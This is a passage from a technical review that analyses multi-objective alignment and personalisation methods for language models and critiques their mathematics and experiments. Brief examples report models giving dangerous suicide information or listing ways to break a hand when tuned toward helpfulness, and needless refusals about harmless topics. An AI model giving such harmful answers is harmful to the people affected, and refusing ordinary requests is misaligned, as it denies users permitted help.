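But some of the finished models may be unacceptable. In HaM's sample responses, one head answered a question about suicide with dangerous information, while another said it couldn't give medical advice. The first head can still be Pareto-optimal, and it increases the hypervolume by extending the front, just as A does by being the most helpful firework response.

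A developer could in principle exclude such heads by moving the reference point. With a minimum harmlessness of 0.4, response A would lie outside the measured region and add nothing to the hypervolume. However, HaM's reference point is in units of weighted likelihood, so no value of z obviously corresponds to an acceptable level of harm. The minimum levels that Agnihotri and colleagues build into training are easier to interpret, but they apply only to averages.

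The simplest solution is for the developer to test the heads before release and withhold the bad ones. This is practical with five heads but harder with RiC, which accepts any combination of scores. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful combinations.

A head's average scores don't show how it will behave on each prompt. Deist and colleagues found that networks whose average losses were well spread could still be badly spread on individual examples. HaM works with averages over the dataset, so five heads that look different in a plot could give nearly the same answer to a particular question. Deist and colleagues instead maximise the hypervolume separately for each example. But one network may then favour the first objective on one example and the second on another, which would make it hard for someone to choose a single model to keep.

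### Small sets chosen in other ways

Several papers from 2026 also aim to produce a small set of options, but none of them uses HaM's likelihood objective.

Kim and colleagues return to weighted sums and ask which weights are worth training models for. Their algorithm, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every preference vector. It starts with a grid of vectors and trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. It checks this using an upper bound. If v lies between two preference vectors, the best achievable weighted score at v is at most the corresponding weighted average of the best scores at those two.

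In the firework example, training with all the weight on helpfulness gives A, and training with all the weight on harmlessness gives C. Both score 0.9 on their own weighting, so the best score at equal weights could be as high as 0.9. A and C reach only 0.55 there, so PALM trains a third model at equal weights. If that model also reaches only 0.55, the search can stop, because no model could beat the better of A and C at any other weighting. For example, with 0.75 of the weight on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, the best possible score is at most the average of 0.9 and 0.55, or 0.725, which A already reaches. A final pruning step drops the third model, leaving A and C.

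Kim and colleagues prove that, with d objectives, the portfolio has at most d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1) models, where μ and α control how much loss is acceptable. For two objectives, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that allows 557 models. The actual portfolios were far smaller:

| Task | Objectives | Vectors in the grid | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
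| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On the safety and assistant tasks, a "model" is a way of combining existing experts during decoding, which requires no further training.

PALM's portfolios generally lost less at the worst-served preference vector than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM obtains more models than it keeps, so this comparison favours it. But a version of PALM that started from an evenly spaced grid, with a similar training budget, also tended to do worse than the original.

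Evenly spaced weights can produce two models that give nearly the same answer. For example, when asked about killing rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights answered almost exactly like the one with all its weight on safety. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and that model's answer differed from those of the two models with all their weight on one objective.

*Vector Policy Optimization*, or VPO, gets its set from a single model. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train a model to write three answers to each prompt, one after another, so that each can differ from those before it. The reward for the set is

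R(S) = the average over random preference vectors w of max over y in S of w·r(x, y).

VPO averages the best member's score over random directions, like the shortcut that HaM does not use. But VPO scores generated text and uses weighted sums instead of the distance along a ray.

That second change affects which answers are worth including. With all preference vectors equally likely, a set containing only A scores 0.55, and adding C raises the score to 0.725. Adding B then doesn't raise it further, because no weighting makes B the best of the three, but it does increase the hypervolume by 0.09.

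When only the best of several answers counted, VPO matched or beat the strongest single-reward baselines on mazes, two kinds of multi-step question and tool calling. Its lead grew with the number of answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues want varied answers so that a search can find the best one under a known weighting, so they did not test whether the set helps people choose.

The most direct answer to HaM's weakness comes from drug and molecule design. In *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, Guevara, De Santi and colleagues (November 2026) trained a single generator, with a KL penalty, to maximise the expected hypervolume of n samples from it. A sample's reward is n times the area or volume it adds, on average, to that covered by n − 1 other samples from the current model. The rewards change as the model does, so the algorithm recalculates them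 after each round of training.

Suppose n is 2 and a model currently gives A or C with equal probability. A adds nothing to another A and 0.14 to C, for an average of 0.07 and a reward of 0.14. B adds 0.15 to either, so its reward is 0.30. Training would therefore make B more common, whereas PALM and VPO would not.

Guevara and colleagues report the best expected hypervolume so far on their peptide and molecule tasks, but they did not test language-model alignment. A high hypervolume across several samples is less useful to a chatbot user, who usually gets one answer, than to a chemist, who can synthesise several candidates and keep the best one. Lu and colleagues instead use hypervolume to guide online reinforcement learning of a single language model.

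## Hypervolume and dominance rank as reinforcement signals

HaM uses hypervolume to determine how much each objective counts in training each model. Lu and colleagues train one model with reinforcement learning, keep the developer's weights on the objectives fixed, and use hypervolume only to set the size of the rewards at each step. ParetoPO, a 2026 method for models that use tools, starts similarly and then switches to advantages based on dominance ranks.

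### A multiplier on every reward

Lu and colleagues first score the initial model on a set of validation problems and store its reward vector in an archive. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Sample responses, score them on each objective and take the weighted sum, using the developer's weights.
2. Multiply every weighted sum by the current multiplier m, then update the model.
3. Score the new version of the model on the validation problems and calculate its gain, which is the hypervolume it adds to the archive.
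4. Set m = 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(gain) for the next step. If the gain is positive, add the new reward vector to the archive.

The function tanh is 0 when the gain is 0 and approaches 1 as the gain grows, so m stays between 0.5 and 2. The floor of 0.5 keeps the rewards from vanishing when a step brings no progress.

Suppose the archive contains only (0.5, 0.5) and the new model scores (0.6, 0.6). With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume rises by 0.11, from 0.25 to 0.36, and the multiplier m is about 0.66. Lu and colleagues say the multiplier amplifies rewards when training finds new Pareto-optimal points, but here it reduces them by about a third, even though the improvement is large. For m to reach 1, the gain would have to be about 0.35. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the total hypervolume cannot exceed 1, so gains of that size must be rare.

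The multiplier's timing is also odd. It reflects the last update but applies to the next batch of responses, so the responses that produced the gain get no extra credit for it.

### What the multiplier can change

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them. With m at 0.5, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.35 and 0.15, and helpfulness still counts for 70% of the total. Lu and colleagues say that they leave the weights unchanged. They motivate the method by objecting that fixed weights miss the parts of a front that curve inwards, but the multiplier doesn't recover those parts. With equal weights in the firework example, B still scores below A and C whatever m is.

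Under GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect at all, because it cancels:

(m·rᵢ − m·mean(r)) / (m·std(r)) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The firework responses A, B, C and D keep the advantages 0.82, 0, 0.82 and −1.63 whether m is 0.5 or 1.9.

This cancellation depends on the division by the standard deviation, which some variants of GRPO leave out. Lu and colleagues trained their models with verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, using the variant Dr. GRPO requires switching the division off, which implies that ordinary GRPO includes it. Lu and colleagues don't list this setting among their hyperparameters. Their GRPO runs with and without the multiplier therefore probably used the same advantages, but only their code could confirm this.

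They also tested REINFORCE and RLOO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. inclusionAI's *grpo series*, the documentation of another training library, lists RLOO without the division by the standard deviation, so the multiplier still scales each advantage, much like a change in the learning rate. The same is true of REINFORCE unless the software normalises its advantages across the batch, which would again cancel the multiplier.

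Scaling the rewards also changes their strength relative to the KL penalty. Maximising m·r − β·KL gives the same policy as maximising r − (β/m)·KL, so a small multiplier keeps the model closer to its starting point. This may help or hurt in a particular run, but it gives the developer no new way to trade one objective against another.

### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments used the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same three pass-or-fail rewards as the PAMA comparison. The 500 mathematics problems came from Math500. The conciseness reward depended on how a response's length compared with the average length of earlier responses, and the clarity reward depended on whether the response contained words such as "first" and "second".

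Lu and colleagues compared the multiplier with fixed weights under three settings. The weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity were (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) in the "accuracy-focused" setting, one third each in the "balanced" setting, and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) in the "efficiency-focused" setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, length in tokens and the clarity score. Each figure is an average over the non-dominated versions of the model from one training run.

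| Algorithm | Weights | Without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy-focused | 83.2 / 701 / 0.962 | 85.0 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO | Balanced | 83.2 / 687 / 0.935 | 82.5 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO | Efficiency-focused | 83.7 / 650 / 0.970 | 84.0 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy-focused | 78.9 / 837 / 0.977 | 80.5 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE | Balanced | 79.8 / 872 / 0.994 | 78.8 / 837 / 0.978 |
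| REINFORCE | Efficiency-focused | 77.8 / 676 / 0.985 | 79.0 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO | Accuracy-focused | 82.7 / 677 / 0.965 | 82.9 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO | Balanced | 82.0 / 720 / 0.940 | 82.3 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO | Efficiency-focused | 83.0 / 565 / 0.967 | 84.3 / 700 / 0.980 |

The multiplier improved all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and never made all three worse, which is better than coin tosses would be expected to do. But one of the four wins came under GRPO, where the multiplier probably cancels. If it does, the two runs in each GRPO row differ only by chance, so chance alone can produce that win's accuracy gain of 1.8 percentage points and saving of 82 tokens. None of the other three wins had a larger accuracy gain or token saving.

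The test set is also small, because Lu and colleagues split the 500 problems into training, validation and test sets. Even if they had tested on all 500, an accuracy of 83% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. REINFORCE was unstable, so they ran each setting three times, with and without the multiplier, and reported the run that converged fastest.

The multiplier did not speed up training either. On average, the non-dominated versions of the model appeared 2.5 steps earlier under GRPO (after 64.0 steps instead of 66.5), but 1.7 steps later under REINFORCE and 1.4 steps later under RLOO.

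Under REINFORCE, the balanced weights produced the highest multipliers but the worst results relative to the baseline. Lu and colleagues suspect that the larger rewards made the updates too aggressive. This explanation fits the view that the multiplier acts as a changing learning rate.

### Moving the weights by gradient influence

The second method that Lu and colleagues propose does change the ratio between objectives. It calculates a gradient gᵢ for each of the K objectives at every step, then updates the weights:

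Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_K),

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(η·Iᵢ/μ),

and divides the weights by their total so that they again sum to 1. The influence Iᵢ is the squared length of the objective's own gradient plus its dot products with the other gradients. An objective therefore gains weight if it still has a steep slope to climb or if progress on it helps the others. The learning rate η and the constant μ control how fast the weights move.

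The method has built-in preferences even though no user supplies them. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by finding the weights whose next step most increases the unweighted sum of the objectives. That sum counts all objectives equally, and, as with MGDA, the units of the scores act as hidden weights.

The rule can also make a conflict worse. The gradients in the MGDA example, (1, 0) and (−3, 1), sum to (−2, 1), so the first objective has an influence of −2 and the second has 7. With η/μ at 0.1, the ratio of the paper's values before the learning rate decays, weights of 50–50 become about 29–71. The first objective was already getting worse at a rate of 1, and the new weights increase this to about 1.8. MGDA would instead put 13/17 of the weight on the first objective.

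In mathematics, a model trained only for accuracy and one trained only for clarity stayed close to each other throughout training, while one trained only for conciseness moved steadily away from both. The method soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the weight it removed to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

Lu and colleagues compared this method with new fixed-weight runs that used a decaying learning rate and practically no clipping. Clipping normally limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. The next table also includes the matching runs from the first experiment. All fixed-weight figures are for the efficiency-focused weights.

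| Algorithm | Fixed weights, first experiment | Fixed weights, second experiment | Gradient influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7 / 650 / 0.970 | 83.5 / 842 / 0.950 | 83.6 / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 77.8 / 676 / 0.985 | 75.5 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 80.2 / 1,202 / 0.868 |
| RLOO | 83.0 / 565 / 0.967 | 83.0 / 824 / 0.940 | 82.0 / 701 / 0.980 |

In the second experiment, the new method beat these fixed weights on every objective under GRPO and REINFORCE, and reached its Pareto front 6.1 steps sooner on average across the three algorithms. But the fixed weights had done much better in the first experiment. Under GRPO they almost exactly matched the new method, and under REINFORCE their responses were little more than half as long as the new method's, but somewhat less accurate. The second experiment seems to have used settings that favored the new method and hurt the baseline.

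A run took 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the multiplier, even though Lu and colleagues calculated the gradients only for the model's middle layers. They prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rate shrinks fast enough. This rules out a collapse onto one objective but doesn't show that training reaches the Pareto front.

Further plots show better trade-offs than fixed weights with three other models and on SafeSQL, a task that requires writing database code that is both correct and secure. With Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy, and both methods helped little. Lu and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may be unable to remove such conflicts. Their methods may therefore work best where the objectives can improve together.

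### ParetoPO: advantages from dominance ranks

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train models to answer questions with as few tool calls as possible. (This is a different team from the one behind SIPO.) Their method, ParetoPO, gives each response one reward for a correct answer and another for efficiency:

exp(−0.7 · |calls made − fewest calls needed|).

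The "fewest calls needed" is the smallest number of calls that any successful response to the question has used so far. If that number is 1, responses with one, two and three calls score 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

The first stage lasts one pass over the training data and uses the multiplier from Lu and colleagues with a smoothed gain. The smoothed gain is the average of its previous value and the latest gain, which reduces the original multiplier's sensitivity to one lucky evaluation. Li and colleagues write that the smoothed multiplier "implicitly reweights trade-offs among objectives", but it cannot do so because it still scales all rewards by the same factor. Stage 1 uses GRPO, so the multiplier should cancel here too if the software divides by the standard deviation.

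The second stage drops the multiplier and sorts the responses to each question by dominance. If the group has N ranks, a response in rank ρ gets the advantage

A = N − ρ + 1 + β · (s − 0.5).

Here s is the response's weighted sum, rescaled so that the lowest in its rank gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If all the sums in a rank are equal, s is 0.5. The constant β is at most 1, so no response gets a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

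For the firework responses with equal weights and β = 1, the calculation is:

| Response | Rank | N − ρ + 1 | Weighted sum | s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.2) | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C (0.2, 0.9) | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D (0.4, 0.4) | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dominance puts B above D, and the weighted sum then puts A and C above B. B's sum is only 0.05 lower, but the rescaling turns any gap between the best and worst sums within a rank into a difference of β. No choice of weights gives B the highest sum, so none would give it the highest advantage.

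All four advantages are positive, even D's. Adding a constant to every advantage makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all responses can't rise by the same amount. But it adds noise when there are only eight responses per question. GRPO's usual normalisation would remove the constant, but the paper's formula omits that step. Questions whose responses fall into many ranks also have more influence. Eight responses that each dominate the next get advantages from 8 down to 1, while eight in a single rank get at most 1.5.

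Ranks can also give strange results on the tool task itself. Suppose one call is enough, and a group contains four responses:

- A correct answer with one call scores (1, 1) and has rank 1.
- A correct answer with two calls scores (1, 0.50) and has rank 2.
- A correct answer with three calls scores (1, 0.25) and has rank 3.
- A wrong answer with one call scores (0, 1) and has rank 2.

The wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the correct answer with three calls. With the experiments' weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for efficiency, a weighted sum would have given the correct answer 0.70 and the wrong one 0.40. Dominance rank doesn't reflect how much more a user cares about correctness than efficiency, and the weights apply only within a rank.

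### Accuracy and tool calls

Li and colleagues tested ParetoPO on mathematics, where the model could use a Python interpreter, and on factual questions, where it could search Wikipedia. They compared it with several methods based on GRPO. ToRL (for mathematics) and Search-R1 (for factual questions) reward only success at the task, while OTC-GRPO and MO-GRPO also reward efficiency. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tool calls. NQ and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions.

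| Method | MATH500, 1.5B model | MATH500, 7B model | NQ, 3B model | HotpotQA, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL or Search-R1 | 77.8 / 2.1 | 82.2 / 2.2 | 40.4 / 1.4 | 31.2 / 1.8 |
| OTC-GRPO | 74.0 / 1.3 | 81.0 / 1.5 | 44.4 / 1.0 | 36.5 / 1.4 |
| MO-GRPO | 71.2 / 2.0 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 41.2 / 1.8 | 32.0 / 1.9 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0 / 0.9 | 84.6 / 1.2 | 48.0 / 0.9 | 42.2 / 1.2 |

ParetoPO dominates every other method in the table. It also does well on harder competition problems, but some of those test sets are tiny. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5B model's 6.7-point lead over ToRL amounts to two problems out of 30. Li and colleagues mark this lead as statistically significant but don't say how many runs the test covered.

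Fewer tool calls went together with more correct answers, so the two objectives conflicted less than one might expect. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make it harder to learn which actions helped. The results therefore show that ParetoPO can remove unnecessary calls, but they are weaker evidence of how it would behave when improving one objective worsens the other.

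The ablations replace or remove one part at a time, using the 1.5B model for MATH500 and the 3B model for NQ.

| Variant | MATH500 | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full ParetoPO | 80.0 / 0.9 | 48.0 / 0.9 |
| Fixed weights instead of the multiplier | 79.1 / 0.9 | 47.3 / 0.9 |
| No stage 1 | 78.5 / 0.9 | 47.0 / 0.9 |
| GRPO advantages instead of ranks | 77.0 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 1.0 |
| No stage 2 | 76.3 / 1.1 | 46.1 / 1.0 |

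Removing the ranking stage lowers scores more than removing the multiplier stage on both tests. Removing the multiplier alone lowers the score by 0.9 points on MATH500 and 0.7 on NQ. If the multiplier cancels under GRPO, these small drops are noise and roughly show how much results vary between runs. Replacing ranks with ordinary advantages lowers the score by 3.0 points on MATH500, which is clearly more, but by only 1.1 on NQ.

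The ablations also suggest that most of the reduction in tool calls comes from the efficiency reward, regardless of how it is combined with correctness. ToRL, which has no such reward, made 2.1 calls per problem on MATH500. The variant with GRPO advantages made 1.0 and was nearly as accurate as ToRL, and ranking reduced the number of calls only to 0.9. On NQ, the same variant beat OTC-GRPO by 2.5 points, compared with ParetoPO's lead of 3.6.

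ParetoPO also requires the developer to choose weights. With a weight of 0.2 on correctness and 0.8 on efficiency, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 71.5%, with 0.6 calls per problem. Li and colleagues call the method robust, which is fair for correctness weights between 0.4 and 0.8, where accuracy stayed between 78.2% and 80.0%.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Li and colleagues give a theorem for each stage. For stage 1, they prove that training eventually finds every trade-off that a weighted sum can reach. The proof assumes that this stage nearly maximises the weighted sum for every preference vector. The method doesn't ensure this, because the algorithm uses one vector throughout, (0.6, 0.4) in the experiments, and the multiplier never changes its direction.

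For the second stage, they conclude that training converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective. But they prove only that training ends where the gradient of the average advantage in a group is zero. A zero gradient has a dot product of zero with every direction, including any that would improve all the objectives, so the proof doesn't rule out such a direction.

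A model that gives only responses B and D shows the gap. Let p be the probability of B, and let each group contain two responses. If the two are the same, both have rank 1 and an advantage of 1. If they differ, B gets 2 and D gets 1, for an average of 1.5. The expected average is then

W = 1 + p(1 − p).

W is highest at p = 0.5, where its gradient is zero. But giving B more often would make the model both more helpful and more harmless, so p = 0.5 isn't Pareto-stationary. The proof also adds random noise to the scores to make the ranks smooth, but this doesn't change the result, because W still treats a group of two Ds the same as a group of two Bs.

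The training rule does better than the theorem in this case. Whenever B and D appear in the same group, B gets the higher advantage, so training moves the model towards B. The error is treating that update as nearly the same as the gradient of W. Li and colleagues do show that the advantages stay bounded however large the rewards are, which helps in practice when one reward has a much wider scale than another.

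### Ranking with more objectives

All the experiments with ParetoPO used two objectives. With more, fewer responses dominate one another, so the ranks carry less information.

A short calculation shows how fast this happens. Take eight responses whose scores on two objectives are independent and never tie, and order them from best to worst on the first objective. The response in place k is non-dominated only if it has the best second score among the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of non-dominated responses is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7. For more objectives, one can apply the same argument repeatedly. If F(n, d) is the expected number for n responses and d objectives, then F(n, 1) = 1 and

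F(n, d) = F(1, d − 1)/1 + F(2, d − 1)/2 + … + F(n, d − 1)/n.

| Objectives | Non-dominated responses out of 8 | Chance that one of two responses dominates the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.25% |

With five objectives, nearly all responses in most groups would be in rank 1, so the weighted sum within the rank would mostly determine the advantages. If all eight responses share rank 1, ParetoPO's advantages are a rescaled weighted sum, and normalising them would give exactly the advantages of ordinary GRPO.

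Because each group is small, sorting takes little computation even when a larger share of responses is non-dominated, as Li and colleagues reply, but this doesn't restore the lost information. Larger groups would help somewhat. With four objectives, about 22 of 64 responses would be non-dominated, or 34% instead of 73%. But the model would have to generate eight times as many responses, which takes far more computation than sorting them.

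Real scores aren't independent. Even with only two objectives, all eight responses are non-dominated if every gain on one objective is a loss on the other. If the objectives agree perfectly, only one response is non-dominated. Dominance rank is therefore least informative when objectives conflict most strongly, which is when a developer most needs guidance.

### Sorting from both ends

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to models that generate images containing text, such as posters. Its three rewards measure whether the text is correct, whether the image matches the prompt and whether it looks good. The model generates 16 images for each prompt, and the method sorts them to find those that no other image dominates, which it uses as good examples. It then reverses all the scores and sorts again to find the images that dominate no other, which it uses as bad examples.

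An image gets an advantage of zero only if another image dominates it and it dominates a third. All other images keep an advantage calculated from their rewards.

The two sets can overlap. In the firework example, A, B and C are non-dominated, while A, C and D dominate no other response. A and C are in both sets, so the sorting can't classify them as good or bad examples. No response is left out, and the advantages of A and C depend on the rewards as before.

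Fan and colleagues compared their rule with alternatives, and the table gives the results for English prompts. Text accuracy is the percentage of text lines that the model rendered correctly, and the other two columns are scores from automatic judges. The harmonic mean comes from an earlier method, RPO, which Fan and colleagues extended from two rewards to three.

| Rule | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Visual appeal |
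|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with GRPO | 72.46 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Only non-dominated images | 72.27 | 0.8990 | 0.2710 |
| Only images that dominate nothing | 72.74 | 0.9019 | 0.2712 |
| Both sets | 73.78 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Harmonic mean of the rewards | 74.00 | 0.9029 | 0.2678 |

Learning from both the good and bad examples gave better text than the weighted sum but slightly less attractive images, so neither rule dominates the other. Learning only from the bad examples worked at least as well as learning only from the good ones on all three measures. The complete POCA method reached 76.51% text accuracy, but the additional gain came from presenting the prompts in order of difficulty, which is unrelated to dominance.

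The harmonic mean did about as well as sorting, although it reduces the rewards to one number. It makes a very low score hard to offset, as taking square roots of the scores does. For the firework responses, it gives 0.50 to B, 0.40 to D and about 0.33 to both A and C. This puts B first, which neither a weighted sum nor ParetoPO's ranking can do, but it also puts D above the two extremes, A and C.

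## Learning a user's weights from comparisons: AMPLe

ParetoPO needs weights from the developer, and models that accept a preference vector, such as Panacea, need them from the user. Few people could supply them. Someone who wants a useful but responsible assistant can't tell whether that means "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" or 0.8 and 0.2, but they can usually read two responses and say which is better.

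*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that estimates a user's weights from comparisons. AMPLe passes the estimated weights to an existing language model that accepts a preference vector, and does not train a language model itself.

### What one choice reveals

AMPLe assumes that each user has a hidden preference vector w* and values a response at w*·r, the weighted sum of its scores. Let Δr be the first response's reward vector minus the second's. The user then picks the first response with probability

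σ(β* · w*·Δr).

β* measures the user's reliability and is unrelated to the KL penalty. When β* is zero, the user answers at random, and at infinity the user always picks the response with the higher weighted sum. Between these extremes, mistakes are most common when the user values the two responses almost equally.

AMPLe keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over all possible preference vectors. The belief starts out uniform. When the user picks the first response, AMPLe multiplies the belief in each vector w by

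L(w) = (1 − 2γ) · σ(β · w·Δr) + γ

and rescales the result so that the total is 1. If the user picks the second response, Δr changes sign. Here β is the reliability that the algorithm assumes, and γ keeps the factor from falling to zero. AMPLe makes β infinite and sets γ between 0 and 0.5, so L has only two values: 1 − γ for vectors that agree with the answer and γ for vectors that contradict it.

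Suppose AMPLe shows a user the firework responses A (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.9). A has the higher weighted sum if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5. If the user picks A and γ = 0.2, AMPLe multiplies the belief in weights above 0.5 by 0.8 and the belief in the rest by 0.2, which moves the belief from 50/50 to 80/20. If the user later sees the same pair and picks C, the belief returns to 50/50. With γ = 0, the first answer would have permanently ruled out every weight below 0.5, even if the user had picked A by mistake.

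AMPLe's estimate is the vector with the highest belief. Because each contradiction reduces a vector's belief by the same factor, this is the vector that contradicts the fewest answers, whatever the value of γ. γ therefore affects only which questions AMPLe asks, which helps explain why Oh and colleagues got similar results with values from 0.1 to 0.3.

### Why the usual update can settle on the wrong weights

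Earlier methods used a finite β and γ = 0. Oh and colleagues prove that this can fail, using a user who never makes mistakes and has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. There are two kinds of question:

- In the common kind, the second response scores 1 point more on the first objective and the same on the other. It dominates, so the user picks it, and this says nothing about the weights.
- In the rare kind, the first response scores 4 points less on the first objective and 1 point more on the second. The user picks the first response, which shows that the first weight is below 0.2.

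Under the usual update with β = 1, a user with a first weight of 0.1 would pick the dominating response only 52% of the time, and a user with a first weight of 1 would pick it 73% of the time. A user who picks it every time therefore looks like someone who cares a lot about the first objective. If the common questions outnumber the rare ones by 19 to 1, the estimate ends up at (1, 0), and asking more questions in the same proportion doesn't correct it.

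The common questions don't distort AMPLe's update, because every weight vector is consistent with their answers. The rare question then narrows the first weight to between 0 and 0.2, and AMPLe picks a value at random from that range. The paper gives an expected error of zero, but the first weight would be off by 0.05 on average.

The counterexample depends on assuming the wrong reliability, because the user is perfectly consistent while β = 1 describes someone who often errs. If the user's reliability were finite and β matched it, the usual update would find the right weights from these questions. Developers don't know a user's reliability in advance, but they could estimate it together with the weights. Oh and colleagues did not test this.

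### Choosing questions that split the belief

AMPLe chooses each question from a pool of response pairs. For every pair, it uses its current belief about the user's weights to predict how likely the user is to prefer each response, and it asks about the pair whose two probabilities are closest to equal. Ideally they are equal, so that either answer counts against half of the remaining belief.

After the user picks A over C, half of the belief lies above a helpfulness weight of 0.69. Among the four firework responses, C and D (0.4, 0.4) come closest to splitting the belief in half, because they are worth the same at a weight of 0.71. If the user picks C, the belief is highest between 0.5 and 0.71. AMPLe would avoid asking about B (0.5, 0.5) and D, since B dominates D and the predicted answer is therefore the same under every weighting.

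Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to within a small distance of the true weights, but only if γ is higher than the user's error rate on the hardest question in the pool. This condition is demanding because a user with a helpfulness weight of 0.55 and β* = 5 would wrongly pick C over A 41% of the time. AMPLe also tends to ask about close comparisons, where such errors are most likely.

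### Results with simulated users

In the experiments, a program answered the questions instead of real people. It used a preference vector chosen by Oh and colleagues and the same reward functions as AMPLe. The objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour for an assistant, and three measures of quality for summaries of online posts. A further test used coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance as objectives for news summaries.

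The table compares AMPLe with three variants that use the usual update, random questions or both. The middle columns show how often the estimated weights predicted the wrong choice after 20 questions. In the noisy settings, about 10% of the assistant answers and 20% of the summary answers were wrong. The last column shows how often, after ten questions, a response personalised with AMPLe's weights beat one personalised with the variant's.

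| Update | Questions | Assistant, no noise | Assistant, noise | Summaries, no noise | Summaries, noise | AMPLe's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Random | 6.1% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 13.2% | 82.35% |
| Usual | Chosen | 4.8% | 5.3% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 83.91% |
| Modified | Random | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% | 75.70% |
| Modified | Chosen (AMPLe) | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 5.8% | – |

Choosing questions rather than asking random ones helped much more with the modified update than with the usual one. With the usual update, responses based on chosen questions lost slightly more often than they won against those based on random questions. The usual update with random questions was more accurate on summaries when the user made mistakes, as one would expect if its main problem is that it assumes the user is unreliable.

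With four objectives, AMPLe converged within 20 rounds without noise and within 40 when β* was 10. At that setting, 9.5% of answers across the whole pool would be wrong, and the rate was probably higher for the close comparisons that AMPLe tends to select.

To make differences between the methods clear, Oh and colleagues chose true weights that many of the possible questions could distinguish from nearby weights. This choice could have favored AMPLe, but in a separate assistant test, AMPLe had the lowest error across the whole range of weights. A bigger practical concern is that every question in the main tests was about responses to the same prompt. When the prompt changed each round, all the methods took longer to find the weights.

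### What a real user might do differently

A real user, unlike a simulated one, may not have a preference vector for AMPLe to find. Suppose someone wants the moderate firework response, B, and picks it over both A and C. Picking B over A implies a helpfulness weight below 0.43, and picking B over C implies one above 0.57, so no weight fits both choices. With γ = 0.2, AMPLe multiplies the belief in weights between 0.43 and 0.57 by 0.04, because they contradict both choices, and the belief in all others by 0.16. AMPLe therefore rates balanced weights as the least likely, even though the user chose the moderate response both times.

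Errors in the reward functions can also distort the weights. If the harmlessness reward function gives a high score to a needless refusal, like those about yogurt, a user who rejects that refusal would appear to care little about harmlessness. AMPLe would then lower the weight on harmlessness for every request, including dangerous ones.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that AMPLe assumes a user has the same preferences in every context. Someone may want full detail when asking about chemistry homework but more caution when the answers are for a child.

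Even a correct estimate of a user's weights can lead to harmful responses. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for the best way to break someone's hand. The model advised against harming others after five questions, when the estimate was still far off, but listed several methods after ten, when the estimate was much closer. A developer could let comparisons determine humour or length while keeping a minimum level of harmlessness that no user can change.

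### Learning the objectives too

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that learns reward functions from users' preferences instead of relying on ready-made ones. PReF starts from a table showing which response each of many users preferred in each pair. It looks for a few reward functions that explain the whole table when each user has their own weights. A new user then answers 10 to 20 questions, and PReF fits that user's weights by logistic regression. It chooses the questions whose answers are most uncertain under its current estimate of the weights.

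PReF's weights don't have to sum to 1, which also deals with the reliability problem. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a consistent user can be fitted with larger weights than an erratic one. Weights can also be negative, for example when someone prefers informal language.

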